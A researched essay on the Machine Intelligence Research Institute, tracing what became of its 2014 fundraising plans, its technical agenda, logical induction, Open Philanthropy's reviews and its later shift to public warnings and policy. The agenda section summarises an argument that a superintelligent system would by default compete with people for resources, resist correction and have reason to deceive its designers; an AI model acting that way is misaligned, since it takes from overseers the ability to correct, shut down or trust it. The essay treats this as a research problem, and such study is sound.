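The list of analyses began with a series of posts by Rob Bensinger, who worked for MIRI, on naturalized induction, the problem of how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent itself. Standard models of an ideal agent put the agent outside its environment. It receives observations and sends back actions, but nothing in the environment can alter or destroy it. A real AI, however, would run on a physical computer that people could damage or reprogram.

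MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* later explained part of the difficulty. An agent that modelled the world in every detail would also have to model itself in every detail, and that model would be as big as the agent. One of Bensinger's posts, "The Problem with AIXI", was about the best-known standard model. MIRI later counted the series as one "semi-technical" report, which is reasonable because the posts mostly explain a problem.

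"Robust cooperation: A case study in Friendly AI research" told the history of the FairBot result, which gave donors useful evidence by letting them follow one piece of research from the start. LaVictoire's *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* also traced the work to LessWrong discussions of decision theory and named it as one of three projects from the April 2013 workshop. Other analyses were further from MIRI's research. They included a list of more than 70 possible studies of superintelligence strategy and a post on whether anyone could really upload Johnny Depp's brain.

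MIRI had also kept a promise from the winter drive by publishing *Smarter Than Us*, a short introduction to AI risk by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford. In December MIRI had planned an e-book, and by July there was also a paperback.

The list also included four transcribed conversations about strategy, some with critics. In a discussion that MIRI published in January, Karnofsky of GiveWell brought two other sceptics, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) records that Karnofsky began by saying that the three of them often talked about MIRI's choices and thought, "That's a bad strategy". Few fundraising appeals point donors to the charity's critics, and these transcripts probably helped a careful donor more than another favourable summary would have.

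The list includes more interviews than anything else. Many of the experts worked on software verification and logic, including Robert Constable of Cornell, who studied how to write programs that are correct by construction. MIRI had an obvious interest in their work, since it was studying how an AI could prove things about code. In the March newsletter, Muehlhauser (2014) listed nine new interviews on a wider range of subjects, from space colonisation to the US response to biological threats. MIRI released another nine by 10 April.

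Donors had little reason to expect MIRI to keep doing interviews at the same pace. In mid-2014 MIRI decided to give interviews a lower priority because each new one seemed to add less. It had begun nearly all of that year's interviews in 2013 or early 2014. MIRI did not mention this decision in its July list, but the list linked to its June plan to finish a few pending strategy projects and then do less work of that kind.

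## What became of the ten plans?

MIRI finished or continued seven of the ten activities it had asked donors to support in July 2014, one of them later than planned. In its next two reports to supporters, it did not mention the other three: a set of tutorials, talks with UC Berkeley about a formal collaboration, and a search for federal research money.

Most of the outcomes below come from Muehlhauser's review of 2014, which he wrote for MIRI in March 2015. The exact dates in 2015 come from Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki page.

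| Plan in July 2014 | Outcome | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an overview of the technical agenda | MIRI published it | By the end of 2014 | MIRI, review of 2014 |
| Develop tutorials | No reported result, but MIRI released a research guide | Guide out by December 2014 | MIRI, December 2014 appeal |
| Write more papers and reports | Seven more technical items, including the overview | By the end of 2014 | MIRI, review of 2014 |
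| Expand MIRIx | Growth from 8 groups to 14 | By March 2015 | MIRI, review of 2014 |
| Hold workshops, including one at Cambridge | The Cambridge conference and six introductory workshops | May to August 2015 | Timelines |
| Finish the book of the Sequences | MIRI released *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* | 11 March 2015 | Timelines |
| Help fund SPARC, a camp for mathematically talented students | MIRI co-sponsored the 2014 camp and planned to sponsor the next | 2014 and 2015 | MIRI, review of 2014 |
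| Discuss collaboration with UC Berkeley | No reported result | None | Missing from both MIRI reports |
| Promote Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | Bostrom spoke at Berkeley, and MIRI ran an online reading group | By December 2014 | MIRI, December 2014 appeal |
| Look into federal research funding | No reported result | None | Missing from both MIRI reports |

### Three plans without an outcome

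When MIRI asked for donations again in December 2014, it repeated six of the July plans, some of them almost word for word, and counted its work on *Superintelligence* as an accomplishment. It gave no reason for dropping the other three.

MIRI had promised only to discuss and investigate its plans for Berkeley and the federal government, and such enquiries often produce no result. The tutorials were a firmer plan, as MIRI had told donors that it was already developing and testing several of them.

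*A Guide to MIRI's Research* was a partial substitute. It was closer to a reading list than a course, directing students to the topics and papers they should study in each area. MIRI offered more teaching in 2015, when it held introductory workshops on decision theory, uncertainty about mathematics and how an agent can reason about its successors.

In 2015, MIRI also won $299,310 for research from a private source, the Future of Life Institute. Of this, $250,000 was for workshops and research over three years, and the remaining $49,310 went to AI Impacts, a project that uses data to study the effects of advanced AI. MIRI still depended on its donors. According to figures it published in 2016, grants supplied only $167,000 of its roughly $1.6 million in revenue in 2015.

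### Papers, groups and hires

MIRI released the seven new papers and reports late in the year. Only two, "Corrigibility" and "UDT with known search order", were out by the December appeal. The other five, including the agenda overview, followed in time for Muehlhauser to count them as 2014 work.

MIRIx grew quickly, reaching 13 groups in five countries by December, and about 85 people had attended at least one of its workshops by March. In early 2015 MIRI began paying especially productive participants for part-time research and hired one of them, James Cook, on contract to help run the programme. Muehlhauser knew of several researchers MIRI might plausibly hire, but he did not say how many had come through MIRIx.

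In 2014 MIRI also invited researchers to Berkeley for a few days or weeks at a time. These visits were not among the ten plans, but they had a clearer link to later research. The visitors included Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski. Garrabrant and Demski later joined the staff, and Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen wrote "Logical Induction", the agenda's best-known result, with three others.

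After July 2014, MIRI held no new workshop until the following May. From 13 to 19 May 2015, it held the event it had promised, a conference on decision theory run with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The Center for Applied Rationality also ran a three-week summer programme for MIRI that July.

SPARC was a much less direct investment in research. The 2014 camp did not teach MIRI's research problems, but it introduced students to effective altruism and to people in MIRI's circle. Muehlhauser reported that at least one graduate was seriously interested in working for MIRI, but most were still too early in their studies. Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, later supported SPARC and credited MIRI with substantial early help.

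### Muehlhauser's verdict on the year

Muehlhauser wrote that the growth of the research programme "fell short of my earlier goals", mostly because MIRI had too few staff to start new recruiting efforts. In the same review he reported that MIRI had gone from one full-time researcher at the start of 2014 to four. But MIRI had hired two of the three new researchers, Soares and Fallenstein, before the summer drive, and the third, Patrick LaVictoire, joined in March 2015.

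The accounts support his explanation. MIRI later put its 2014 budget at $950,000, about $290,000 less than it raised in contributions that year, so a shortage of money probably didn't hold back hiring. But some of the money arrived at the very end of the year, through the winter drive. MIRI could also have spent more of it on operations staff, whom Muehlhauser was still trying to hire in March.

The programme grew faster after that. By autumn 2016 MIRI had seven technical researchers and a budget of about $1.75 million. The 2014 donors had therefore helped pay for an expansion that mostly happened later, and the value of that expansion depended on whether the agenda was good.

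### The problems on the agenda

Soares and Fallenstein wrote the overview, "Aligning superintelligence with human interests". They argued that more resources help with almost any goal, so a superintelligent system would by default compete with people for resources and resist attempts to correct it. They proposed work on six problems:

- How should an agent learn about a world that contains the agent itself?
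- How should it choose when other agents can predict its choice, or when copies of it face the same decision?
- What probability should it give to a mathematical statement that it has not had time to prove or disprove?
- How can it trust a successor more capable than itself? The work on tiling agents belongs here.
- How can designers build a system that lets them correct it or shut it down, and has no reason to deceive them? MIRI called this property corrigibility.
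- How can a system learn what people value, when nobody can write it down exactly?

The first four concern how an agent reasons, whatever its goals. MIRI called them "highly reliable agent design" and did most of its work on them. Soares and Fallenstein thought researchers could make progress on this foundational work before anyone knew how to build a superintelligent system.

### What "Logical Induction" achieved

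The clearest progress was on the problem of unproved statements. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Soares and Jessica Taylor released "Logical Induction" in September 2016.

Ordinary probability theory handles this problem badly. If an agent accepts the axioms of arithmetic and its probabilities fully respect logic, it has to give every provable statement a probability of 1, even if the proof would take a million years to find, and no real reasoner can do that. Someone who has not calculated a distant digit of π, for instance, should think it about as likely to be 5 as 3, though the digit is already fixed.

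MIRI wanted a method that respected known logical relations, so that the probabilities of two claims that can't both be true never add up to more than 1. MIRI also wanted it to learn from patterns, such as each digit seeming to turn up equally often in π. Soares (2016) explained in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* that MIRI already had a separate method for each task, but that the simple versions did not work together. "Logical Induction" came from attempts to combine them.

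MIRI described the result as a method for assigning reasonable probabilities to conjectures in a way that "outpaces deduction", meaning it can reach a sensible estimate before anyone finds a proof.

MIRI did not intend this as a practical algorithm. When a reviewer objected that one of the earlier methods would take exponential time, Soares replied that the existing ideal methods could not be computed at all, so a method that a computer could run in principle was progress.

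In 2015 Soares had set MIRI the "very ambitious" goal of developing, by 2020, a full theory of an ideal agent that is part of its own environment. He thought logical induction was a promising step towards that theory, but was unsure how much more progress it would make possible. At the end of 2020, MIRI was still reporting new frameworks for parts of the problem, including one for reasoning when none of an agent's hypotheses is exactly true.

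### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, the largest grant MIRI had received until then, after one of the most thorough outside reviews of MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy had considered giving about $1.5 million a year for two years but decided against it because of "strong reservations" about the research.

MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour newer staff, so the review is better evidence about the agenda than about the papers donors had heard about in July 2014. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers read each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student, and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

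The reviewers generally found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. One exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar that implemented some of MIRI's ideas about self-trust in theorem-proving software. Its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have done this. The advisers compared the reviewed work as a whole to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. This comparison is a little harsh, since MIRI had submitted only a selection of its work.

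The advisers had more serious doubts about the agenda's relevance. Most did not think solving its problems was crucial to making AI safe. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. The leading AI systems have since come from deep learning, so this objection is stronger now than in 2016.

Open Philanthropy said it made the grant anyway partly because it was unsure of its own judgement. Few people were clearly qualified to assess the work, and Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy also wanted more researchers and a wider range of approaches in the field, and it credited MIRI with drawing attention early to the problem of giving AI the right values.

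MIRI (2016) responded that the criticisms were generally reasonable. But it thought two of the papers deserved more credit, because they contained the separate methods that led to logical induction. Soares agreed that neither paper was very compelling on its own. The reviewers could hardly have seen the connection, since "Logical Induction" was still unpublished and MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed that result.

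Soares also answered the objection that real AI systems won't reason by formal proof. He and Fallenstein had conceded most of this in 2014. But he argued that any general AI would have to handle uncertainty about things it could not fully work out, and that logic was the simplest place to study that uncertainty. If a system's rules of thumb approximate a method that doesn't work, they probably won't work well either. This argument is a reasonable case for studying the problem, but it does not show that the solutions would carry over to neural networks.

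MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed without much longer discussions with its staff. Open Philanthropy noted that this was to be expected whether or not the research had made substantial progress. The correct prediction was therefore poor evidence that the work was good, but it was also a reason not to treat the reviews as final.

One commenter on MIRI's autumn 2016 appeal doubted that experts would need so much persuading and bet $1,000, payable to charity, that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favourable. The commenter lost the bet. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) cites as a major reason a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher whom others in the field considered outstanding.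 Overall, its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of MIRI's research, but more confident than before that the work had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

### From research to warning the public

By then MIRI's leaders were turning to a new research programme. They began it in 2017, kept most of it private, and used it to look for a basis for AI other than the usual methods of machine learning. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed". He did not know whether this was because of the way they had carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

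This verdict applied only to the 2017 programme, and a smaller group at MIRI continued to work on the 2014 agenda. But the 2017 programme had been MIRI's largest focus for several years, and its failure left Soares and Yudkowsky without a plan they believed in. MIRI had plenty of money at the time and expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, nearly eight times its 2014 budget.

In January 2024, MIRI (2024) wrote that progress on aligning smarter-than-human AI had been small across the whole field, "including at MIRI", compared with what was needed. It now thought technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction.

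MIRI had also become more hopeful about politics. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made people take AI more seriously, and the public and policymakers had responded better to warnings than MIRI expected. MIRI therefore made policy and communications its main work, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Lisa Thiergart, who contributed to the announcement, disagreed in a footnote. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run, and that technical evidence aimed at regulators and AI companies would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

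The change was hard on the people who still worked on the 2014 problems. A commenter on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter (MIRI, 2024) wrote that researchers who had left MIRI still had no new institution to work in. A network set up for several of them had raised little money.

By December 2025, MIRI had a communications team and a governance team, and supported only "a small amount" of its own technical alignment research. Soares and Yudkowsky had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller. The governance team had drafted an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence and was studying how governments could check each other's compliance.

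MIRI continued in this direction in 2026. In June it launched AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary service. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) explains that the service also covers subjects such as jobs and privacy, in the hope of reaching readers who don't already worry about extinction. In October MIRI updated a memo that collected Chinese statements supporting international cooperation on AI.

Soares, now MIRI's president, no longer saves for retirement. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reported in late October that he thinks humanity probably has less than ten years left.
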